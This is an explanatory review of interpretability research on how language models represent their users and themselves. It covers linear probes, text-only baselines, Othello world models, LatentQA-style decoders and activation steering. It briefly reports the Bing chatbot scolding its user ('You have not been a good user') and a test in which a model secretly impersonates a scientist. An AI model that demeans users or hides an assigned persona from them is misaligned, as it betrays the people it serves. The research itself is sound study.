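# Internal models of the user and of the system in neural networks: how they are found, read and displayed

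## What a user model and a system model are

A chatbot built on a neural network may represent both the person it is talking to and itself in its internal activity. A user model is whatever the network represents about that person, true or false. A system model is whatever it represents about itself, such as its knowledge, role or current activity. Both terms come from *The System Model and the User Model* (2023), by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University. The essay is about interface design and draws on two conversations with chatbots.

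One of them took place in Portuguese, in which a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT began with masculine forms and still used them when the user asked for help choosing clothes for a formal event. It switched to feminine forms after she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress. The switch would not have been visible in English, although a user who gives a name and asks for a description in the third person can bring out something similar. The other conversation was with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the press reported it widely in February 2023. Bing told its user, "You have not been a good user," and said of itself, "I have been a good Bing."

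Neither case proves anything about what happens inside the system. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that the switch to feminine forms reflects the statistics of the training text, and that even a giant Markov chain, a program that picks each word from tables of what followed the preceding words, could have produced it. They guess that ChatGPT instead holds an internal variable for the user's gender, and that the word "dress" changed its value. For Bing, they conjecture a stored judgment of the user and a corresponding model of the system itself. Testing these claims requires a vocabulary for describing what a network computes.

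### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other current chatbots, each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one token position to another, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, each part reads from a running vector and adds its own output to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If h_ℓ stands for the stream after layer ℓ, then,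 leaving out a rescaling step,

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream as it stands after the attention step. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have written so far. From the last one the network computes probabilities for the next token. If a guess about the user's gender shapes the next word, it has to be somewhere in these numbers.

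The simplest approach would be to look for a single number, or neuron, that rises when the user seems to be a woman. Researchers have found such neurons for some concepts, but Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. This is why researchers are interested in directions. A vector of, say, 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space that doesn't line up with any single axis.

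The standard illustration comes from the word vectors of early language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". The common difference is a gender vector, v. To read gender from an activation vector h, one multiplies each number in h by the matching number in v and adds the products. The sum measures how far h lies in the direction of v. A linear probe, a simple classifier that learns its weights from labelled examples, does this reading. To change gender in h, one adds a multiple of v to h. Doing this during a run to see how behaviour changes is called steering.

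Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong hypothesis is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. Many cases support the weak hypothesis, but each concerns a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. One set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of analogies like the one above but under 30% on a larger test. Finding a gender direction in one chatbot therefore doesn't guarantee that the same chatbot has an age direction, or that its successor has a gender direction. Barez and colleagues caution that even where steering along a direction works, the network may also represent the same concept in other ways.

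### The world model hypothesis

Viégas and Wattenberg base their 2023 essay on the conjectures that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they interact with, and that these models are natural things to show to users. A Tesla's touchscreen already displays a model that engineers built in deliberately, drawing the cars and lanes the software has inferred. Viégas and Wattenberg contend that networks contain such models even when nobody builds them in, and that for most systems, the models of the user and of the system will be the most useful to display.

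The underlying idea, which they call the world model hypothesis, is that the important aspects of a network's behaviour can be tied to an interpretable model of some element of its world. They take it seriously mainly because people who look for interpretable representations often find them. Vision networks have neurons for curves, lamps and floppy ears. One text model had a neuron that tracked sentiment. Probes have recovered syntax, word senses and relations between colours from the activations of language models.

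*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest example, a small transformer trained on transcripts of Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on a grid and flip the discs they enclose. The network received only lists of moves, written with 60 tokens, one for each square open to play, without the rules or any description of the board. It learned to propose legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. When the researchers removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, it still made almost no errors on games it had never seen, which rules out plain memorisation. They then trained probes to recover the board from the activations. Nonlinear probes got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, against about 26% for the same probes on a network with random weights. The researchers also altered the activations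 until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped, and the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

A user's character, unlike an Othello game, has no exact state that anyone can check. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, takes the opposing view that a language model stitches together bits of language from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Viégas and Wattenberg call it "certainly plausible" that a model is a "haphazard" collection of statistics, and they do not regard the question as settled.

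Later work has not settled the question. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly, and the law of gravity implied by its predictions was nonsensical and changed with the sample of data. Networks trained on Othello had a similar weakness, carrying over to new tasks the set of legal next moves more than the board itself. By contrast, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compared several language models by a different method and found stronger support for an internal board. *Entity tracking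 emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) describes the evidence as "inconsistent across domains".

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a network can represent the board in a form that researchers can read and edit and still rely on shortcuts for much of what it does. In the second half of an Othello game, for instance, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, accept that many networks probably combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb. They speculate that the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems is a local world model, which operates only in some contexts.

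Viégas and Wattenberg think the weaker form of the hypothesis is enough to make the case for a display. In this form, a network has at least some world models, or some functions of its activations, that affect its behaviour in a general way, alongside any amount of inscrutable memorised statistics. *Dashboards for AI* (2025), a revised version of the essay, adds that a limited number of important dimensions may suffice. A gender readout, for example, only has to track a quantity that exists in the network and affects the answers, without explaining why ChatGPT writes as it does.

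In 2023, nobody knew whether any such quantity existed in a chatbot. The authors called their argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system. In a footnote, they jokingly left the Portuguese example for readers at OpenAI to check. Direct evidence came later, much of it from smaller models whose activations anyone can inspect. For example, in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) both read and changed inferred traits of the user in three open models of seven to eight billion parameters.

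### Two senses of "system model"

The term "user model" is fairly clear, but "system model" has two senses. In the narrow sense, it is a representation of the system, such as something in the activations that stands for the network's own knowledge or its role as an assistant. In the loose sense, it is any internal feature tied to the system's overall behaviour. Viégas and Wattenberg introduce the term as the network's model of itself but deliberately use the loose sense, so as to include, for instance, a feature that indicates whether the system is writing fiction or fact. They avoided the word "self-model" because of its connotations of consciousness, and they do not claim that a system with a system model is self-aware in any strong sense.

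The loose sense is reasonable for a display, since the fiction light can help a user decide how far to trust an answer whatever the feature represents. It is a poor basis for conclusions about self-representation, because a feature can be a useful measure of the system's state without being the system's representation of that state. For example, a feature that is active while a chatbot writes a story may simply register the text's genre, and may be just as active when a user pastes in a chapter of someone else's novel. To show a system model in the narrow sense, a researcher would have to show that the feature distinguishes the system's own case from other cases.

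### What to ask of a readout

A readout is a value or sentence that someone extracts from a model's activations to report what the model represents, such as "user: female, 80%". One can ask whether the activations contain the information, whether the model uses it, and whether the label names it correctly.

It is hard to show that a network contains an internal model, because the input may already contain the answer. If the user has written "my husband and I", a classifier can make a good guess at her gender from the words alone, so a probe that does equally well on the activations shows little about the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input yields the same result. They point out that even crude counts of which words occur together contain rough information about gender and geography. A readout from the activations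 therefore has to score higher than a classifier that sees only the text.

A model can also represent information without being able to use it reliably. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave open models long sequences of unrelated words that traced a random walk over a hidden grid. The models' activations for the words came to mirror the grid. But when the models had to apply a simple rule that requires the grid, such as "move two squares down", they got about 40% right on the easiest layouts and mostly less on others. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The researchers call such representations inert. A user could see a perfectly accurate readout of an inert representation and learn nothing about why the chatbot answered as it did. To test whether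 a model uses a representation, researchers can intervene to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes too, as it did when the Othello researchers flipped a disc.

Othello also shows how a label can be wrong. The original study found that linear probes did badly at telling black squares from white, and concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. The network represented whose disc it was rather than its colour. If a designer had found the "mine" direction and labelled it "black", the display would have been right on black's turns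 but wrong on white's. Similarly, a direction labelled "age" in a user model might track formal writing, and the two would agree often enough to mislead.

Philosophers have proposed similar criteria. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three from Harding, under which activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the model uses that information for its task, and if they could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the possibility of misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and need not be a criterion. Even if it is left out of the definition, the possibility of error has a practical consequence for user models.

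### Judging a user model by the model's belief

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation Transluce, gives an example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and the language model infers that the user is French. When the user asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, the model gives the rate for the euro, and when the user asks for the capital, it answers Paris. If the user is in fact a tourist from Ohio, a readout of "French" is wrong about the user but correct about the model. A readout of "American" would hide the inference that explains the model's answers.

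A readout is accurate if it matches what the model believes about the user, even if that belief is wrong. "Belief" here means a state that shapes the model's answers in a consistent way, and does not imply consciousness. Whether the belief is correct is a separate question, but an important one for the user.

Holmov and colleagues state that a model's belief about a user has no external ground truth. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and take its probabilities over the options as the belief. Choi and colleagues measure what they call revealed belief. They continue the conversation with questions, such as where to renew a driver's licence, whose answers depend on a trait of the user, and a second language model judges which trait each answer assumes. They also trained a decoder, a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about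 them. Its score depends on whether its answers are compared with the user's actual trait or with the model's revealed belief. In real conversations, it agreed with users' actual gender 61% of the time and with the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

The request used to measure a revealed belief can distort the result. When Choi and colleagues asked two versions of Meta's Llama model for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. For the smaller version, they found two requests that worked for gender, a mock Wikipedia infobox and a mock obituary. For the larger version, and for every other trait they tried on those real conversations, they found only heavily biased requests.

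## Reading a user's traits from activations with linear probes

A linear probe avoids the problem of biased requests because it uses the activations rather than the chatbot's text. But it needs conversations labelled with the users' traits, and much of the disagreement about what probes have found is due to where those conversations came from.

### Training a probe

To probe for a user's gender, researchers collect conversations, label each one 1 if the user is a woman and 0 if not, and run the network on them. From each conversation they save one vector, x, from the residual stream at a chosen token and layer. The token has to come late because attention in these models only carries information forwards, so a vector from the middle of a conversation can't reflect what the user wrote afterwards. Researchers can't tell in advance which layer will work best, so they usually train a separate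 probe on each.

The probe is a list of weights, θ, one for each number in x. It computes

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

⟨x, θ⟩ is the same weighted sum used to read gender from a word vector, and σ turns this score into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if the vector is x = (1.2, −0.4) and the weights are θ = (2, 1), the score is 2 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.4) = 2.0, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88.

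Logistic regression, the usual training method, finds weights that make the correct labels probable. The penalty for each example is −ln of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. If the probe assigned 0.88 to "female", the penalty is about 0.13 if the user is a woman and about 2.1 if the user is a man. Adding a multiple of (y − p)x to the weights reduces the penalty, where p is the probe's probability for "female" and the label y is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. For a woman, y − p is 0.12, and one full step moves the weights to about (2.14, 0.95) and the probability to 0.90. For a man, the weights would move about seven times as far in the opposite direction. Repeating this over all the examples brings the weights to a compromise between them. The resulting probability is the probe's estimate, fitted to the researchers' labels, so the 88% in a display that shows "female,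 88%" is not a measure of the chatbot's certainty.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples is very weak evidence that it can read a trait. A real activation vector has thousands of numbers, and a linear classifier with more weights than examples can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and measure accuracy on conversations kept out of training. They can also shuffle the training labels and retrain, which should reduce held-out accuracy to chance.

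### The first probes for a user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, tested the idea of a user model on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They chose four traits: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. No suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations. For gender, the instruction gave the user's gender and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The instructions for the other traits were similar, and some asked for the trait to appear directly in the user's messages.

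The researchers checked the assigned labels by asking GPT-4 to guess each trait from the finished conversations. Its guesses matched the labels 93% of the time for gender, 95% for socioeconomic status and 88% for age. They gave no figure for education because GPT-4 could not determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it.

After the user's last message, Chen and colleagues appended an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, "I think the {attribute} of this user is", with the name of the trait filled in. They took the vector at the sentence's last token, a list of 5,120 numbers, and trained one probe for each value of each trait, such as "adolescent" against all other ages. They held out a fifth of the conversations for testing, and probes on the best layers reached accuracies of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. Performance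 levelled off at roughly 300 to 500 training conversations per value. They call these reading probes, to distinguish them from a second set trained for steering.

Accuracy generally rose with depth. The researchers took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up information from the raw text, but it is weak evidence. The last token is the same in every conversation about a given trait, so its vector starts out identical in all of them, and a probe at the bottom of the network could do no better than chance. Accuracy has to rise as attention adds information from the conversation, whether that is an inferred trait or a trace of words such as "husband".

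Asking the chatbot directly worked much less well. When the question was put in the user's voice, Llama-2-Chat named the right gender only 10% of the time, mainly because it declined to guess in 88% of the conversations. When the researchers made it start its reply with a version of the unfinished sentence, it was right 86% of the time. In one conversation they also used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to its intermediate layers. The correct gender was the predicted word until the last two layers replaced it. This is in some ways better evidence of a user model than the probes' accuracies, because it uses no classifier trained on labels, but it is a single example.

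The researchers also tested the gender probe on human writing. They took 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was on record, put five comments from each into a message to the chatbot, and applied the probe without retraining it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for men and for women, was 0.85. That is impressive for a probe trained only on invented conversations, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how well a classifier trained on the same conversations would do using only the words of the comments.

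### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Two years later, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) made that comparison for the original conversations. Garg starts from the premise that a probe's score has to be read against two reference points, because the same 0.6 can be impressive on one dataset and trivial on another.

Let T be the trait or other quantity to predict, I the full input that the model received, and O some simple description of that input. Then

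floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor.

Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains once O is fixed, and E averages it over cases. If O leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, the floor is 0.6. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.6 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.6 recovers none of the headroom between them, and one that scores 0.8 recovers half. The headroom can disappear if the simple description is already enough to predict the trait, which raises the floor, or if even the full input is little help in predicting it, which lowers the ceiling.

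For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy in place of explained variation. The ceiling is usually impossible to estimate for a language model, so Garg sets it to 1. The floor can be computed from the original texts and labels alone. A common way is to turn each text into a list of word counts, give less weight to words that occur in most texts, and fit a logistic regression to the lists, as described in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). This classifier works the same way as the probe but weighs words instead of activations. Garg counts single words, pairs of words and short runs of characters.

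In principle, these counts contain almost all the information in the text, and activations can't contain more about the user than the text they come from. The floor therefore measures what a simple classifier can learn from the training examples, and the headroom is what the network adds through its prior knowledge or its computation.

Some well-known probes pass this test. In Othello, a classifier that has a record of who placed each disc, but doesn't work out flips, gets about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black, white and empty is less accurate than this baseline, while the one for "mine", "yours" and "empty" closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Probes for whether a statement is true also do well on kinds of statement they weren't trained on. Published probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations,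 while a classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons did no better than chance.

The probes for user traits do not pass this test. The table compares them with Garg's text-only classifiers. The last column gives the scores of the text-only classifiers that Garg trained on conversations GPT-3.5 wrote and tested on conversations Llama-2-Chat wrote. The released data for education contain no conversations by Llama-2-Chat.

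| Trait | Chance | Text alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Text alone, across sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's score falls within the interval for the text alone. The text-only scores leave just 0.02 to 0.08 of headroom, so the share of it that a probe recovers is unstable. A probe that scores two points above the text for gender recovers 27%, while one that scores one point below it for education recovers −24%. Garg therefore compares the raw scores. The text-only score is about the same (0.91 to 0.98) when only the user's side of the conversation is used, so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote.

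Some of those cues probably have little to do with the traits. The floor drops to between 0.76 and 0.90 across sources, which Garg attributes partly to the style of the model that wrote the text. Word counts also predicted the assigned age better than GPT-4 did, and predicted education almost perfectly where GPT-4 often could not tell. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 had no training examples, but it suggests that the classifiers learned patterns in the generated text that a reader wouldn't recognise as signs of age or schooling.

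The accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 therefore cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model or, as Garg points out, that it lacks one. If the text makes a trait obvious, a probe would score the same on a network with an excellent model of the user as on a network with none. The text-only classifier's scores don't affect the evidence from steering, in which changes to the activations changed the chatbot's answers. The next step could be to train the probes themselves on one source and test them on the other, as in the experiments on truth. If a gender probe stayed near 0.94 where the text-only classifier fell to 0.76, the network would clearly be adding something.

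### Separating stated traits from stereotypes

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already raised a different objection to the role-played conversations. The models that wrote them conveyed a user's traits largely through stereotypes, so nobody could isolate the effect of stereotypes on the chatbot. The researchers trained their probes only on introductions. Some stated a trait, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and others revealed nothing and were labelled "no information". The probes reached 100% accuracy, as one would expect when the text states the trait. The more informative test was to apply the same probes to conversations built from templates, where the user never stated a trait but mentioned, say, a fondness for miso soup.

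On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the race probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of those without stereotypes. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When the user asked the models directly, none of them named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time.

Results from this design are much harder to explain by wording, because the introductions used to train a word-count classifier would not have mentioned miso soup. However, the conversations included the chatbot's replies, and if a reply recommended other "Asian" dishes, a simple classifier could use that word. Testing a text-only classifier on the same transfer would settle whether wording explains the results. In conversations without stereotypes, the probes for Gemma and Llama also drifted towards "child" as the user's age, although the user had said nothing about age. It is unclear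 whether the models represented the user as a child or the probes failed on text unlike their training data.

### What real conversations reveal

Tests with templates or role-play don't show how much a chatbot can tell about an ordinary user. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of real English conversations whose participants had reported their own traits. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 by 1,220 people in India and the United States.

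They first asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful open model than the ones they probed, to infer seven traits from each PRISM conversation. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of right answers when a model picks one option per user. The baseline is always giving the most common answer.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
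| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Only the first two beat the baseline. The researchers then trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the probes had to distinguish all the values of a trait, the best had a macro F1 (which counts every group equally) of around 40 out of 100. With two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 50, the best reached around 70. In some of the later layers, nearly all the probes beat baselines that guessed at random or chose the most common answer. They were not compared with a classifier that saw the text, so even these modest scores could come from the wording.

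The scores here are far below 0.94 to 0.98, for which there are several possible causes. One is that the conversations may reveal little about the users. Most of those in the Community Alignment Dataset opened with a ready-made prompt, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry, and we can't learn about users from prompts they didn't write. If the conversations do contain too little information, no method could do much better.

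The labels Neplenbroek and colleagues used to train the probes also record what users reported about themselves, not what the model believed about them. If a model infers that a woman who writes about Linux is a man, training penalises a probe for reading that belief correctly. Choi and colleagues likewise found that their decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often than the user's actual gender. A probe can therefore predict users' real traits poorly even when the model holds a strong but mistaken belief about the user.

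Longer records reveal more about a user. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users stated their demographic traits. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer each user's age group, gender and country. The table compares its weighted F1, which gives larger groups more weight, with the score of a conventional classifier that used features of the histories.

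| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Feature-based classifier | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The language model clearly adds something to the simple features for country and gender, but very little for age. Half of the correct and stable guesses about gender and country needed no more than the first 5% of a history, though 5% of a long history can be many messages. Zaman and Garimella also had the model write a short rationale before each answer, which improved its accuracy and may have contributed to these results.

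The model correctly identified only half of the women, and often missed the others because they asked about software or finance. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. It took many Pakistani and Nigerian users for Americans or Britons because they wrote fluent English or showed technical skill. The experiment prompted one model to infer these traits from another chatbot's logs, so it shows what a model can infer when asked. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made the same inferences while it was answering.

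### Topic or demographics

A display of a user's traits is most useful if those traits affect the answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether they do by adding questions about salaries, medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits and politics to the end of the real conversations. The answers differed slightly between demographic groups. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

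The researchers then used regression to predict the answers from the users' traits and from many features of the conversations, including emotion, politeness, readability and topic. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for work. A direct comparison on Gemma shows roughly how large the effects are, given as average differences in recommended salary between two users.

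| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, and changing the group adds $4 to $25. Most of the variation remains even when the topic and group are both the same.

Topic and demographics are related, however. Younger people in PRISM talked more about job searches, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Users in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and the models more often told people who had talked about pets to see a doctor. When the researchers added topic to the regressions, the influence of demographic traits fell by about 15%, so topic accounts for only a small part of that influence. Topic and user traits are also harder to separate than the regression suggests. Someone who mentions a tight budget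 changes the topic but also reveals something about their finances. A model that lowers its salary recommendation in response may well be using a model of the user, even if that model isn't made up of demographic traits.

These results come from paid participants, single conversations and questions that the users never asked. Still, if "looking for work" predicts a low salary figure better than "age: 18–34" does, a designer has good reason to doubt that age is the right explanation.

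### What a probe needs before its output becomes a label

The simplest requirement is a text-only baseline, trained on the same labels and the same split of the data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a strict rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the most common answer and a classifier trained on the text. The number to report is the gap between the probe and the stronger of these two baselines. Probes can meet this standard. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe told ten emotions apart with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for a word-count classifier and 10.6%, close to chance, for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The simple classifier could get most of the probe's score from the words, but not the last nine percentage points.

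A probe for a chatbot's users also needs data from real users, preferably people who chose their own topics. All of one person's conversations should go together in either the training set or the test set, or the probe can succeed by recognising individuals. The data should include plenty of conversations that reveal nothing about the trait, so that the probe can learn to return "unknown". Even a probe trained this way can fail on conversations that differ from its training examples, as the drift towards "child" shows. Self-reported traits can only show whether the readout is right about the person, so the researcher also needs a measure of the model's revealed belief.

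Finally, a probe that meets both conditions may still be reading a representation that doesn't affect the model's output, and ruling this out takes a causal test. For user traits, the test should hold the topic fixed. Researchers could take conversations about the same job search, change only the activations that the probe labels as age, and see whether the recommended salary changes. If it doesn't, age is the wrong label for whatever lowered the figure, even if the probe predicts the user's age accurately.

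## Decoders that describe a model's beliefs in words

Chen and colleagues needed a separate probe for each value of each of their four traits. Each new trait, such as the user's country, job, religion or exercise habits, would need new labelled conversations and new probes, and a probe can't detect a belief that nobody thought to label. A decoder that answers questions about activations in words avoids both problems in principle. A designer could ask it what the chatbot assumes about the user's job without training anything on jobs. However, a decoder can produce a plausible answer even when the activations don't contain one, whereas a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

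### How LatentQA works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named the task in *LatentQA* and trained a decoder for it. The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, whose activations they want to interpret.

To build a training example, the researchers put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. The subject model answers in pirate slang, and a stronger language model writes a question about this behaviour (how will the assistant speak?) and its answer (like a pirate). The researchers save the subject model's activations from a middle layer and insert them at the bottom of the decoder, where the first words of its prompt would normally go, followed by the written question. They then train the decoder on 16,732 examples of goals, personas and facts, adjusting its weights to make the written answers more probable.

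The decoder could do well at this by copying the word "pirate" from the activations of the instruction. Some examples therefore include only the activations from the question about the sky. Attention has already carried some effect of the instruction to those positions, and the decoder has to learn to recognise that effect.

In one test, the subject model had secret instructions to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only activations from the user's messages, but it led to the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did with the whole conversation. Accuracy rose from 12% with a model of one billion parameters to 92% with eight billion. A linear probe couldn't be used because it would have needed labelled examples of each scientist in advance.

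### Measuring revealed beliefs at scale

Choi and colleagues at Transluce applied the method to user models in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The decoder's training answers had to describe the model's revealed beliefs about the user, so the researchers needed a way to measure a very large number of these beliefs.

To each follow-up question about a trait, such as what to wear to a friend's wedding, the subject model writes several replies. For each one, GPT-4.1-mini answers a multiple-choice question about which value of the trait the reply assumed, with "none of the above" among the options. The revealed belief in a value a is the judge's average probability for it:

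p(a) = average over replies of (1/m) Σ_j p_judge(a | reply, order j),

where the sum runs over m random orderings of the options, because a judge may favour whatever comes first. If one reply recommends a dress and the judge gives "female" 0.9, and another recommends either a dress or a suit and gets 0.5, the revealed belief in "female" is 0.7.

The training data, called SynthSys, covers 80 traits with 3 to 20 values each. A system prompt, the hidden text that precedes a conversation, reveals a trait, and the user then asks a question. For example, the prompt might reveal that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might ask how many calories to eat. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the model's most probable value was the intended one and the system prompt raised its probability at least slightly. Without the second condition, Llama would seem to have learned from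 the prompt that a user lives in the United States, when it assumes this by default.

This filter left 78,964 of 399,232 examples for the smaller model and 109,514 of 421,632 for the larger one. Two stronger language models checked the remaining examples again and wrote questions and answers about the assumed trait. As in the pirate example, the decoder received activations only from the user's message, so it couldn't copy the trait from the system prompt.

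Two other datasets, SelfDescribe and PRISM, test whether the decoder works on different material. SelfDescribe consists of 4,000 first-person descriptions that language models wrote to suggest a gender, country, occupation or religion without stating it, for example through a love of kimchi stew. About 2,600 passed the filter for each model. For revealed gender in the smaller model, the researchers kept the PRISM conversations in which the mock infobox and the mock obituary agreed. For everything else in PRISM, they compared the decoder with what users had reported about themselves.

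### What the decoder reads correctly

The first test, which the researchers call consistency, is whether the decoder's answer matches the revealed belief. They trained some decoders without six of the traits, including gender, age group and marital status. These decoders still did about as well as, or better than, asking the subject model an open question directly, except on the countries, occupations and religions in SelfDescribe. Decoders trained on all 80 traits beat linear probes trained on the same data. The probes were at a disadvantage because they received activations from only five tokens, but they also transferred poorly to conversations in a new format.

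The smaller model's decoder was only slightly better than direct questions at identifying the actual gender of PRISM users (61% against 56%). It agreed with the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' actual gender did, which supports the concern about training probes on self-reported traits.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder's accuracy on users' actual gender was 47%, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for a multiple-choice one. The low scores for direct questions suggest that the model mostly declined to choose, and Choi and colleagues think direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. But the decoder's accuracy was still below the 49.8% that Neplenbroek and colleagues got on PRISM by always naming the most common gender, so this result doesn't show that the decoder can tell users' genders apart.

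Much of the reading ability also didn't depend on the new data. A decoder trained on the original LatentQA examples did about as well on PRISM and almost perfectly on SelfDescribe. The new data made a bigger difference to steering.

### Steering through the decoder

The second test is control: changing the activations until the decoder's answer changes should also change the model's behaviour.

Suppose the subject model assumes a user is Swiss, and the researchers want it to assume the user is in Lebanon. They have GPT-5.1 write ten questions about the user, with answers that fit Lebanon. They then calculate how a small change to each number in the activations would affect the decoder's probability of giving those answers, and adjust all the numbers slightly to raise that probability. After 20 of these steps, they put the altered activations back into the subject model and check whether its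 replies now assume a user in Lebanon.

The outcome depended on which layers the decoder read. When it read a single middle layer, its answer changed almost at once, but the subject model's behaviour changed much less. When it read the residual stream at every layer, the subject model gradually came to assume the new trait for most of the pairs tested. Reliable control therefore required every layer, although one is often enough for reading.

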